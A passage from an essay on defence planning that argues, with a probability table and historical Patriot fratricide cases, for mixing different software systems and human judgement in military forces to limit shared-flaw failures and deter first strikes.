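| Programs in the force | Chance of losing everything, separate flaws | Chance of losing everything, half the risk shared | Connections | Chance of a serious connection fault |
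|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10 | 18% |

The second program brings most of the benefit. A force with five programs has ten connections to test but is hardly safer from a shared flaw than a force with two. The percentages are not directly comparable, because a connection fault might destroy one aircraft, while a shared flaw could disable a whole fleet. Connection faults are still serious, since one led a Patriot battery to shoot down the Tornado and kill its crew, and each added program creates more connections where they can occur. A common data standard would reduce the number of connections, but every program would then share any flaw in the standard.

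A mixed force already has some of this variety, as Ukraine does with its radio-controlled and fibre-optic drones. An old rule-based tracking program is unlikely to fail in the same way as a neural network. Planners could therefore keep some old systems as a reserve, but this would work only if crews kept training with them.

People can provide variety too, if they do not all rely on the same software. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that an "algorithmic monoculture" removes the differences in thinking that let people notice what a shared model misses. Two headquarters that consult the same model may agree because they made the same mistake, as the two Patriot batteries may have done before the F/A-18 was shot down in 2003.

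Variety can also make a first strike less attractive. If a rival has found a way to disable a program that the whole force uses, it might put F at 0.8, which gives a threshold of 25% when S is 0.2. If half the force runs unrelated software, F might be only 0.5 and the threshold 62.5%. This deters the rival only if it knows about the second system, but a government can disclose that the system exists without explaining how to defeat either one. It could even invite foreign observers to an exercise where it switches the first system off.
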